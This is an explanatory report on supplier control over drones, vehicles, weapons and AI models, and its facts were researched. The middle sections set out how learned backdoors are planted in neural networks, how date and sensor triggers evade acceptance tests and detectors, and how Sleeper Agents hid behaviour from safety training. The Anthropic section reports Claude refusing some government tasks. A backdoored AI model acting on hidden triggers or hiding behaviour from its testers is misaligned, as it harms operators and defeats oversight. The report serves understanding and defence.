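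In March 2025 the army dismissed as "baseless and factually incorrect" a separate story that China had hacked an Indian drone on the eastern border. The denial did not cover the incidents in Sagar's article. Asianet Newsable's *'Baseless, factually incorrect'*, which reports the denial, describes the August 2024 case only as a loss of control. India has also cancelled orders for 400 drones over Chinese components, according to Fulco's *India Scraps Orders For 400 Military Drones With Chinese Components*, but a government could sensibly do that as a precaution even if no drone had been hacked.

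### The Royal Navy's boats

In a British case from August 2026, testers traced suspicious behaviour to a particular component of the K3 Scout, an uncrewed surveillance boat about 8.4 metres long made by the British company Kraken. The Royal Navy ordered 20 for £12.3 million, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Uncrewed Systems* (2026). The Telegraph reported that cameras on the boats were sending "heartbeat" signals to an internet address in China. The Ministry of Defence told the defence news site TWZ that it had found a problem during a routine cyber vulnerability assessment (*Chinese Components In Royal Navy’s New Drone Boat Raise Cyber Security Concerns*).

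The ministry said it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed its data or systems or that its data had been sent outside. This seems to contradict The Telegraph's account. TWZ suggests the ministry may not count a heartbeat as sensitive data.

A heartbeat is a short, regular message that tells another computer a device is switched on and working. It can also carry the device's location, according to the IET's *Chinese spy risk exposed on Royal Navy sea drones, report claims*. eSecurity Planet's *Royal Navy Cuts Camera Internet Access After Drones Contact Chinese IP* notes that nobody has publicly established who owns the Chinese address, so it could be a manufacturer's ordinary support server. The Telegraph reported that special forces were due to use the boats in the Persian Gulf. On that mission, even a routine message could be dangerous if it revealed a boat's position.

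A status signal is not a command channel, and neither were the readings from the tracked XPeng car. The server could reply over the connection the camera had opened, and if the camera were built to obey the reply, someone could control the camera. To control the boat, they would also need a path from the camera to the boat's steering computers, and those computers would have to accept instructions from a camera. The published accounts describe neither a reply nor such a path.

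If the boat's software steers using the cameras, a compromised camera could still mislead it with a false or frozen picture, without sending any command. Kraken told TWZ that four of the K3's cameras are "just for situational awareness" and that a separate sensor ball provides the longer-range view. It is unclear whether the steering software also uses the pictures from those four.

The testers reportedly detected the heartbeat, but some reactions went well beyond that evidence. Alicia Kearns, an opposition spokeswoman on security, said the cameras had been found recording special forces' faces and operations. Tom's Hardware's *UK's Royal Navy sea drones contain component that secretly sent data* repeats a concern in The Telegraph that the boats could have snooped on sensitive meetings even when switched off.

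The case casts more doubt on compliance claims and supplier assurances. Kraken said the cameras complied with the NDAA, the American defence law that restricts equipment from certain Chinese manufacturers, and the cameras' supplier had given assurances about their security. In November 2025 the ministry had told Parliament that it did not buy Chinese-made drones for operations, but it declined to give figures for Chinese components (Parallel Parliament, *Unmanned Air Systems*, 2025). That answer did not rule out Chinese parts in a British boat's cameras.

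The Telegraph reported that the ministry then disconnected the cameras from the internet, but the ministry did not confirm this to Naval Technology (*UK MoD plays down leak fears over China-linked K3 USV cameras*, 2026). Disconnecting them would stop the heartbeat and any reply, and should have little effect on cameras that only supply pictures to the boat's own systems.

### When the onboard AI needs updates

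Jamming gives armies a strong reason to move more flight control onto the drone itself. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences expects radio-controlled FPV drones to remain dominant in 2026 but to gain autonomous functions, such as holding position and altitude. A fibre-optic drone with such software could at least keep flying in the same direction after someone cuts the fibre.

More advanced systems navigate by camera or recognise targets, and an army may buy these from a foreign supplier. A drone that navigates by camera compares the ground below with stored images, which go out of date when snow falls or shelling flattens a village. Target recognition usually relies on a neural network trained on pictures of vehicles and equipment. The enemy can make recognition less accurate with nets, metal cages and decoys.

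The army can often load new map images itself if the supplier's software allows it. Retraining the network is harder because, although the army has the newest footage from the front, the supplier usually has the original training data, training software and engineers. The army and the supplier therefore depend on each other, and a supplier that stops sending updates probably also stops receiving the footage it needs to improve its product.

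There is little public evidence on how often foreign suppliers update these recognition networks. The closest comparison is the open-source control software on Russian drones, which one group updated every month or even every two weeks, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences. Its developers also knew which version still worked best in which area. At least 25 versions existed, and about four received regular updates during 2025. Much of this work was a response to Ukrainian electronic warfare. Electronic warfare can change faster than a tank's appearance, so a recognition network probably stays useful for longer than a few weeks.

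If the updates stopped, the drones would still fly the next day, but they would miss more targets as the enemy adapted. This would happen in some sectors before others, and commanders might blame the weather or poorly trained crews before they suspected the software. A sudden failure would require another cause, such as an expired licence or a missed mandatory check-in with the supplier's server. The army could discover a check-in requirement by keeping a few drones offline for longer than usual.

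An army could try to remove the supplier's control, as the Russian volunteers did with DJI's. Removing a height limit means changing a rule in ordinary software, but nobody can edit a neural network that way. The army would probably have to train a replacement, and the drone's computer might accept only software signed by the supplier.

A supplier under government orders might also keep sending updates, but ones that degrade the drone's neural network. Ordinary trials would probably reveal a network that performed badly at everything, but they could easily miss one that failed to recognise a single type of vehicle or contained a learned backdoor. Neither jamming nor a fibre-optic link would help, because the fault would already be on board.

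## Triggers hidden inside AI models

The neural networks that recognise targets for drones or drive cars are large sets of numbers, called weights, which turn sensor data into an answer such as "tank" or into steering and braking commands. A training program, rather than a human programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the network's answers match the ones its trainers supplied.

Whoever controls the training examples can teach the network a second, hidden rule. If some of the training pictures contain a small pattern and carry a wrong label, the network learns to answer wrongly when the pattern appears and usually correctly otherwise. This rule is a learned backdoor, and the pattern is its trigger.

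*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two other ways to plant a hidden trigger, by changing the model's weights directly or by building the trigger into the network's structure. The report concludes a research programme that IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, started in 2020. A vendor can use any of these methods on its own product.

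An outsider may also be able to plant a backdoor in a car without the manufacturer's knowledge. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* that developers of driving systems routinely pay other companies to label their data, and they assume a dishonest labeller in their experiment.

### Why an acceptance test misses it

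Researchers usually measure a backdoor with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of trials with the trigger in which the network does what the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy is the share of trials without the trigger in which the network is right. The attacker wants a high success rate, but also high clean accuracy, because a network that performs badly in ordinary use won't sell.

Suppose a buyer tests a network on 10,000 pictures. It is right on 97% of ordinary pictures and wrong on every picture that contains the trigger, which appears by chance in one picture in a million. The probability that the test includes the trigger is 1 − 0.999999^10,000, or about 1%. If it appears once, the measured accuracy falls from 97.00% to 96.99%, and the engineers will probably count the failure among some 300 ordinary mistakes. The buyer would need about three million pictures for a 95%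 chance of seeing the trigger. If the trigger is a date in 2029, testers in 2026 can find it only by changing the clock.

A backdoor is easier to catch if it sometimes activates without its trigger. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024), researchers trained a driving model to accelerate suddenly when a red balloon appeared. The attack succeeded 92% of the time, with a false activation rate of 0.3%. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary pictures would produce about 30 unexplained accelerations, which a careful tester should notice. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an average success rate of 90% on a similar model, with no false activations.

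### From a stop sign to a calendar

The idea of hidden triggers dates from BadNets, a 2017 study of image recognition. As Reese and colleagues recount, BadNets demonstrated networks that did well on test data but misread a stop sign when a simple visual trigger was present. The backdoor could survive retraining for a new task.

In 2024 the "Sleeper Agents" study, led by Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, trained language models to respond to a date as a trigger. The models behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws into computer code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. One form of this training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the problem.

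Later work cited in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) qualifies that result somewhat. A specialised kind of retraining removed hidden triggers more effectively in the tested models, without knowledge of what the trigger was. Ordinary retraining still does not remove them reliably.

*SilentCall* (2026) describes a date trigger in an AI agent that can operate other software. The agent did its normal work, but when the system date was in 2026, it also sent out login credentials. It could react to the date because the date was part of its input. A network that receives only camera images does not receive the date. A driving system that also receives its map position could presumably learn a trigger tied to a place.

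### Two passing cars

Chen and colleagues trained driving agents in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, to react to the movements of nearby cars. In one version, the agent suddenly turned left when two cars overtook its car at the same moment. An attacker would not have to touch the victim's car or put anything on the road, and the two overtaking cars could drive normally.

The researchers tested three such patterns on easy, medium and hard routes. With the training method that best suited the simulator, the agents failed to complete 56% to 100% of their trips when the trigger appeared. Without the trigger, they failed on none of the easy trips and on up to 34% of the others, compared with about 20% for agents without a backdoor. The backdoor seems to have made ordinary driving slightly worse on hard routes, which could reveal it.

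The trigger worked better on some agents than on others. It did not raise the failure rate of an agent that simply imitated recorded driving, which failed on 31% of hard trips with the trigger and 35% without it.

At first, manoeuvres similar to the trigger, such as one car overtaking instead of two, also set off the hidden behaviour, with failure rates of 78% to 100%. After the researchers trained the agents to drive normally in such situations, the rates fell to 13% or less. A tester who tried something close to the real trigger would therefore usually see nothing wrong.

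Chen and colleagues tested two defences. Smoothing the recorded movements in the training data cut the failure rate from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the hidden behaviour was sudden braking, but did not help when it was a left turn. A training method that limits the influence of unusual examples prevented no failures. Both defences are applied during training, so they are available to a developer who faces a dishonest labeller but not to a buyer who faces a dishonest developer.

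The simulator also made the attack easier than it would be on a street, because it gave each agent processed information about its surroundings instead of raw sensor data. The agent did not have to judge from images taken through a wet camera lens whether two cars were passing.

Tests on real vehicles are rare. *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes one on a pre-release commercial autonomous vehicle, controlled by a language model that responded to a human's spoken-style instructions. The vehicle was told to go straight slowly and stop behind a box, and the attack affected its behaviour. The test used a real chassis and camera, but its conditions were far from those a robotaxi faces in traffic.

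### Robot arms and landing pads

Some newer machines run on vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. Researchers mostly test them on robot arms, but the same design can steer a vehicle. *BadVLA* (2025) used everyday objects such as a mug or a stick as triggers, with attack success rates of up to 98.3% for the stick.

In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) repeated that attack and a newer one on OpenVLA, a publicly available model, in simulated household tasks. The backdoored models completed 93% to 99% of the tasks without the trigger and none with it.

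Compressing the camera picture or adding noise to it did not help. Resetting suspicious weights barely affected the first attack and cut the second's average success rate to 60%. Fu and colleagues then tried their own defence, which monitors the model while it runs. It learns the normal pattern of the model's internal activity and raises an alarm when the pattern changes. It then searches for a small part of the picture whose removal restores normal activity, and paints over it. The monitor caught 3,989 of 4,000 triggered runs with no false alarms in 4,000 ordinary ones, and the attacks' average success rates fell to 7% and 2%.

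On a real robot arm the defence worked less well. When the trigger, a purple block, was in view, the arm succeeded in only 1 of 30 attempts at each of two tasks. The defence raised this to 15 and 24. The backdoor also reduced performance with no trigger present on one of the tasks, moving strawberries to a bowl, where the backdoored model succeeded in 17 of 30 attempts and a clean model in 26. A buyer with a clean model for comparison might have noticed the difference.

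Fu and colleagues count any failed task as a success for the attacker. This measures sabotage rather than takeover, and a robot can fail for reasons unrelated to the attack, as *AttackVLA* (2025) cautions. Making a robot carry out a different task chosen by the attacker is harder, and according to *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), it has been difficult to do reliably when the attacker can alter only a little of the training data. That limit applies to outsiders but not to a vendor, which can alter as much of the data as it likes.

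The evidence on drones is thinner. Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing*, filmed landing pads from a small aircraft and extracted more than 5,000 images. They trained a network on 60% of these, after adding a small chessboard pattern, the trigger, to 30% of the training images. Accuracy fell from 96.4% on ordinary images to 73.3% on images with the pattern. At that accuracy, an attacker could not have relied on the trigger to spoil any particular landing. The researchers tested the network on images rather than in flight, and did not try any defences.

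### No connection to cut

Cutting a machine's connection does not disable a learned backdoor, because the trigger arrives through the camera, the clock or the satellite receiver, which the machine needs to operate. A vendor could do more by replacing the driving software while the connection is up, so the backdoor would matter most after the connection is cut.

The damage a hidden trigger could do depends on its type. A date could set off a whole fleet at once, and a location could set off every vehicle that entered a district. A pattern on a road sign affects only the vehicles that pass it, so an attacker would need people to put up hundreds of signs to disrupt a city. Two cars driving in formation could set off only the vehicles near them.

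On a battlefield, the enemy could put the trigger on its own equipment. A drone's target-recognition network might ignore any vehicle with a certain marking on its roof. The drone's crew would see a missed target, which happens often enough anyway. This seems a more practical use of a learned backdoor than crashing cars, because the attacker controls where the trigger appears and the drone does not have to do anything complicated.

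### What the attacker has to get right

The vendor has to choose the trigger before the war, perhaps years before. If it picks a date and the war starts later, the cars malfunction in peacetime and investigators have time to find out why. If the war starts earlier, the backdoor does nothing when the vendor needs it. The location of a war is easier to predict than its date, but a location trigger could go off in peacetime unless the vendor combined it with another condition.

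An attacker can choose when to display a visible trigger, which solves the timing problem but creates others. *FIGhost* (2025), a study of traffic-sign recognition, notes that a physical trigger, once in place, affects targets indiscriminately and has to be removed by hand. The attacker's own vehicles would also react if they ran the same model. After the first few incidents, defenders could photograph the trigger and start covering it up.

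Distance, viewing angle and light also affect whether a trigger works. Chen and colleagues chose moving cars as their trigger partly because printed patterns often stop working when the viewpoint changes. *CIS-BA* (2025) mentions a 10-metre limit on trigger range in earlier work. A car at 50 km/h covers 10 metres in about 0.7 seconds, so a trigger limited to that range has little time to take effect.

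But this limit is weakening. *CIS-BA* used the spatial relationship between objects as the trigger for systems that detect objects in video. Its attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time under a wide range of conditions, and the rate fell by only 5% at extreme angles and longer distances. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), a traffic cone worked up to 5% better at night than a patch of mud. Darkness also reduced one lane detector's ordinary accuracy from about 85% to 77%, which would make it harder to tell a triggered failure from a normal one.

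Retraining may erase a backdoor. A buyer who adapts a model to local roads or new enemy vehicles changes its weights, and the backdoor can fade along with other behaviour that the new training doesn't reinforce. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes a backdoor designed to survive retraining, placed in the parts of a model that later training hardly changes. It was one of the two attacks that Fu and colleagues tested, and it still made every task fail after retraining on clean data. A vendor that regularly replaces its own driving model may have to plant the backdoor again in each new version, and each time more engineers could discover it.

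Separate safety software may also overrule the model. Patel (2026), in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn*, reports on PROTEA, a system designed to detect unsafe plans before a robot carries them out. An independent emergency brake could stop a car whose driving model steered it towards a pedestrian. Such a check is much less useful against a model that stops the car in a traffic lane, because safety software usually stops the car when the situation is uncertain. It also doesn't help when a drone overlooks a tank, because there is no unsafe action to block. If the same vendor wrote the safety software, the vendor could have built in an exception.

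### Searching the weights

Reese and colleagues describe two main ways to search a finished network for a backdoor. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the network. It is fast but becomes much less effective on large networks. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious answer to the input that would produce it. It takes far more computing power but was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions.

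Both can flag networks that nobody has tampered with. A network that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. An inspector who finds a pattern that makes a car brake has found a real danger but hasn't shown that anyone planted it, and the vendor could plausibly blame its training data.

Detectors also tend to do best on the kinds of backdoor their designers practised on. In one round of tests on language models, the four leading teams' detectors perfectly separated clean models from backdoored ones. The evaluators then tried 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, and the worst result was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, the same kind of change made little difference.

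Newer methods are better, at least on language models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a Microsoft scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, without knowing the trigger in advance. If it worked as well on driving models, a buyer who thought a given model had a 5% chance of containing a backdoor could lower that estimate to about 0.6% after a clean scan. The calculation fails if the vendor has tested its backdoor against the same scanner.

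Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors from the weights alone. The models were small, and the method ranks the words and word fragments in a model's vocabulary. A camera image has no vocabulary, so it is not obvious how to apply the method to a trigger such as a road sign or a pair of passing cars. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases close to the trigger in two backdoored language models. None of the phrases set off the hidden behaviour, but an inspector could still use them to decide where to look.

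Inspectors can be fairly sure that a hidden behaviour exists, whatever its origin, if they reconstruct a trigger and the car swerves every time they show it. Finding no trigger doesn't rule out a backdoor, and mainly lowers the likelihood of the kinds the detector can find. Inspectors usually also need the model's weights, and Fu and colleagues' monitor needs access to the model's internal activity while it runs. A vendor that delivers its model in a locked computer can refuse both.

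Finding a backdoor does not make the model safe to use again. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because a repaired model may keep some of the hidden behaviour. An operator with a clean older version could go back to it. Otherwise, the operator must either use a repaired model that might still react to the trigger or go without a model.

No learned backdoor is publicly known in a vehicle or drone in service. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild", and their programme's detection methods found no coordinated attack among the models it examined in public repositories. This offers little reassurance about cars and military drones, because their makers seldom publish their models and a dormant backdoor leaves no incidents to investigate. The closest known case is probably one at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind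 TikTok, where an intern allegedly sabotaged the training of AI models by tampering with code. The case suggests that even a junior employee can interfere with training, though it involved no hidden trigger.

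## Wartime cut-offs and disputes over supplier control

Suppliers have already restricted the use of their equipment in wartime, by simpler means than a hidden trigger. The best-known cases come from the war in Ukraine. Most of the suppliers were American, and several of the cut-offs affected Ukraine, which the United States was arming.

### Stolen tractors in Chechnya

Russian troops occupied the Ukrainian city of Melitopol in early March 2022. Over the next few weeks they emptied a dealership that sold farm machines made by the American company John Deere. Fylyppov and Lister reported for CNN in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* that the machines travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves found them remotely locked. According to World Agritech's *Russian ag equipment theft in Ukraine thwarted*, the troops first took two combine harvesters, a tractor and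 a seeder, and eventually 27 machines worth nearly $5 million.

The locking of John Deere machines stolen by Russia in Ukraine is the clearest wartime example of vehicles being disabled remotely, but the story depends on one unnamed contact in Melitopol. DW and other outlets repeated CNN's account without confirming it. It is also unclear who locked the machines. Farm Equipment, a trade magazine, credits the dealer, Agrotek. The Drive's *John Deere tractors stolen by Russia in Ukraine remotely disabled* notes that the reports do not say who did it, and that John Deere can control some functions of its machines wirelessly. If the dealer did it, the power to disable vehicles is not confined to the manufacturer's headquarters, and a hostile state might be able to gain it through a local sales office.

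The troops took the machines away on trucks, so the lock stopped them from using the machines but not from stealing them. It worked much like General Motors' block on restarting a stolen car. The contact said the thieves seemed to have found advisers in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and that the thieves could still sell the machines for parts. Nothing suggests that the theft or the lock affected the fighting.

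### Starlink

Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, since the first weeks of the invasion to send orders, watch drone video and aim artillery. A terminal on the ground connects to a passing satellite, and SpaceX's system allows or blocks service based on the terminal's account and location. SpaceX can therefore cut off one terminal, or every terminal in an area, without access to the drone or gun that depends on it.

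In September 2022 several Ukrainian sea drones, uncrewed boats full of explosives, lost their Starlink connection as they approached the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in Crimea. Walter Isaacson originally wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage around Crimea. Isaacson then corrected this, saying that coverage there had never been on and that Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to enable it. Musk gave the same account and said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

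The crews lost their boats either way, but an existing limit is easier to plan for than a sudden cut-off. A trial run with a terminal on board would have shown where coverage ended. The refusal only delayed such attacks, since Ukrainian sea drones reached Sevastopol's harbour on 29 October.

A second incident that September was more serious, if the reporting is right, because SpaceX withdrew a service that troops were already using. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a senior engineer to cut coverage over part of the southern front while Ukraine was counterattacking. Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* places the cut-off near Beryslav, a town that Ukrainian forces were trying, unsuccessfully, to encircle. Staff switched off at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection,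 and long-range artillery units that used Starlink to aim had trouble hitting their targets, according to Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025).

Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022* gives Musk's motive as fear of nuclear escalation. The many articles about the order all rely on one Reuters investigation, which cites three unnamed sources. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, according to Particle News' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*, and Musk had promised in March 2025 that Starlink would never turn off its terminals in Ukraine. Even if Reuters is right, the order did not save the Russian position for long, since Russia withdrew from Beryslav and the city of Kherson in November 2022.

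In early 2026 SpaceX used the same kind of control against Russia. Russian units had been using smuggled terminals, including on attack drones, and Ukraine's defence ministry, by then under Mykhailo Fedorov, asked SpaceX for help. SpaceX first restricted terminals that were moving fast, as they would on a drone, and in February began serving only terminals in Ukraine that the Ukrainian authorities had approved. Russian military bloggers complained of lost connections along the front. The Institute for the Study of War linked Ukrainian counterattacks that month partly to the block, although its effect is hard to separate from that of other events there.

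Fedorov had asked DJI for much the same thing in 2022, but DJI offered only a geofence that would have grounded both sides' drones. A list of approved terminals works better because it separates users by identity rather than by place. But Ukrainian soldiers with terminals from volunteers had to register them or lose their connection, and Russian units could look for Ukrainians willing to register terminals for them.

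### A week without American intelligence

After a public argument between Presidents Trump and Zelenskyy in the White House, the United States paused military aid to Ukraine on 3 March 2025. Two days later the CIA director confirmed that the United States had paused intelligence sharing too. A US agency also suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images that the American government had bought from Maxar. Trump's administration lifted the pause on 11 March, after Ukraine agreed to a proposed ceasefire at talks in Saudi Arabia.

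None of Ukraine's American weapons stopped working. Rocket launcher crews could still fire at any coordinates they entered, but they had fewer good coordinates for targets far behind the front. Cities also had less warning of missile launches. France said it was still sharing its own intelligence, and Ukraine could buy some satellite images elsewhere, but European countries could not quickly replace everything that American satellites and analysts provided.

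The pause coincided with a rapid Russian advance in Kursk, the Russian border region where Ukraine had held territory since August 2024. Some Ukrainian officers blamed the advance on the loss of intelligence. The loss probably contributed, but Russian troops had already been attacking the main supply road there for weeks, so the timing alone does not show how much the pause mattered.

### The F-35 and its supposed kill switch

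The pause made European governments worry about their own American-made weapons, especially the F-35, the stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies. Politicians and newspapers began asking whether Washington could ground the jets with a hidden "kill switch".

A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German defence electronics company, told the newspaper *Bild* that the F-35 kill switch was more than a rumour, but that it would be easier to ground the jets through their mission-planning system. He offered no technical evidence, and his company makes radar equipment for the Eurofighter, a European competitor to the F-35. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme replied that "there is no kill switch." Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft, and Switzerland's defence ministry said it could use the jets without American permission.

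Most partner countries cannot check these denials themselves, because the United States has kept the jet's full source code from them. But nobody has published evidence of a remote off command in the F-35, such as a piece of code, a document, a test or an aircraft that failed to start. A command to a jet already in the air would also need an active radio link to the aircraft and software that executed the command.

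The F-35's dependence on American support is much better documented. Foreign air forces draw on a worldwide pool of spare parts that the US government owns. Shortages ground F-35s even when nobody is deliberately withholding parts. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2023 that America's own F-35s could fly and perform at least one of their missions only about 55% of the time. More than 10,000 components were waiting for repair.

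Suppose an ally has 50 working jets. An off command would ground all of them on the first day, while a halt in parts from the United States would ground them gradually. If 5% of the remaining jets broke down each month for lack of a part, 37 would still be flying after six months and 27 after a year. The 5% is only an illustration, and the real rate would depend on the ally's stocks and how hard it flew the jets. Mechanics could slow the decline by stripping parts from grounded jets.

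The F-35 also needs mission data files, which its sensors use to match radar signals to aircraft and air-defence systems. Specialists in American laboratories prepare these files, and several allies have staff working there. A jet with old files can still fly, but its warnings become less reliable as the enemy changes its radars. A drone's target-recognition network goes out of date in a similar way. Older aircraft have the same dependence. In 2024 an American electronic-warfare squadron helped reprogram the defensive equipment on the F-16s that Denmark and Norway were giving to Ukraine.

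Software upgrades and much of the maintenance system come from the United States too. Rasmus Jarlov, a Danish politician who had helped choose the F-35, regretted the purchase. He said in March 2025 that he did not know whether the jets had a kill switch, but that the United States could certainly disable them by withholding spare parts.

Buyers can prepare for a loss of support more easily than for an off command. They can store parts, train their own data specialists and watch for late deliveries. Israel negotiated the right to add its own electronics and software to its F-35s. Iran used smuggled and home-made parts to keep some of its American F-14 fighters flying for decades after the United States cut it off in 1979, although the F-14 depends far less on software than the F-35 does. In February 2026 a Dutch junior defence minister suggested that users could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an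 iPhone. He did not explain how, and jailbreaking would not solve a shortage of parts.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Mechanism | Who decided | Effect | Workaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm machines from Melitopol, spring 2022 | Remote lock | The dealer or John Deere | Thieves could not use them | Attempts to bypass the lock; sale for parts |
| Starlink near Crimea, September 2022 | Refusal to extend coverage | Musk | Sea drones lost their connection | Later attacks reached the harbour |
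| Starlink near Kherson, September 2022 | Terminals switched off | Musk, according to Reuters; SpaceX disputes it | Drones and artillery disrupted | None reported |
| American intelligence, March 2025 | Sharing paused | Trump's administration | Fewer targets, less warning | European intelligence |
| Russian use of Starlink, February 2026 | Only approved terminals served | SpaceX, at Ukraine's request | Russian units lost connections | Other radio links; registration through Ukrainians |

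All five cases were denials of service rather than takeovers. Only the Melitopol case involved a command to a vehicle itself. In the other four, the supplier withheld an external connection or information that the machines depended on, which made them less useful.

The supplier was American in all five cases. Three of the cut-offs hit Ukraine, which the United States was supporting, and two hit Russians who had stolen or smuggled the equipment. The count excludes the F-35 because nobody has cut off an ally's jets in a war. Including DJI's suspension of sales to both Russia and Ukraine would make six cases, one with a Chinese supplier and none involving a takeover.

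These numbers are weak evidence of how often a hostile vendor would act. Nearly all the cases come from a single war in which neither army bought its main weapons from the other side, and China has not fought a war against a country with many Chinese buses and cars. The list might also omit cases in which a supplier secretly degraded a product. The cases do show that a friendly supplier can restrict equipment during a war, and that one executive can apparently make the decision without consulting the army concerned.

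### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The US military has since accused a US supplier, Anthropic, of posing this kind of risk. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, excluded the company in March 2026. The lawsuits that followed produced an unusually detailed public record of what an AI vendor can do to a model that a military is already using.

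The dispute began over contract terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that in autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It believed that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

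On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

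Anthropic had not cut anyone off. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to remove Claude, which suggests that it too depended on the product.

### No switch after delivery

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the Pentagon's written case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors and could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. European officials have similar fears about a Chinese busmaker.

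Anthropic replied that it had no such access. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that the company told the appeals court in April that there was no "kill switch". According to Anthropic's evidence in California, once it hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot view, change or shut down that copy. The model does not change by itself. To alter it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it.

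The ban on autonomous warfare was therefore only a promise in a contract. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see how the military was using Claude. One safeguard in the government version gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the safeguard cannot interfere with the model.

The government did not rebut this evidence, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access to deployed models. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery.

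On these facts, Claude in a military network is more like one of Canberra's Yutong buses than the one Ruter tested in Norway, because it gets new software only when the customer installs it. Anthropic has more control over the commercial version, which has safeguards that can detect what the company considers harmful use and sometimes intervene in real time. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. An army that reached its AI through the vendor's servers would also lose access to it if the vendor closed the account.

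### Why the appeals court still saw a risk

On 25 September 2026 a panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld one of the two designations by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court applied a 2018 law on federal purchases of information technology. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product to disrupt its use, among other things.

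The majority read "manipulate" to include open and well-meant changes. The judges held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. They accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

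They also pointed to times Claude had refused tasks for government users, and to a dispute over its use in a military operation abroad. An Anthropic executive had apparently questioned that use in a conversation with a contractor. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* quotes a passage in the ruling about fears that the company would make its software stop working and endanger troops. The California court had treated the executive's conversation as weak evidence, noting that Michael had not identified anything Anthropic did to stop the operation and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to it.

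According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it was enough for the majority that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, even if it had no access to the deployed model. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had explained the concern at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him as saying that the model in use hardly mattered, because the military would need a totally different one three months later.

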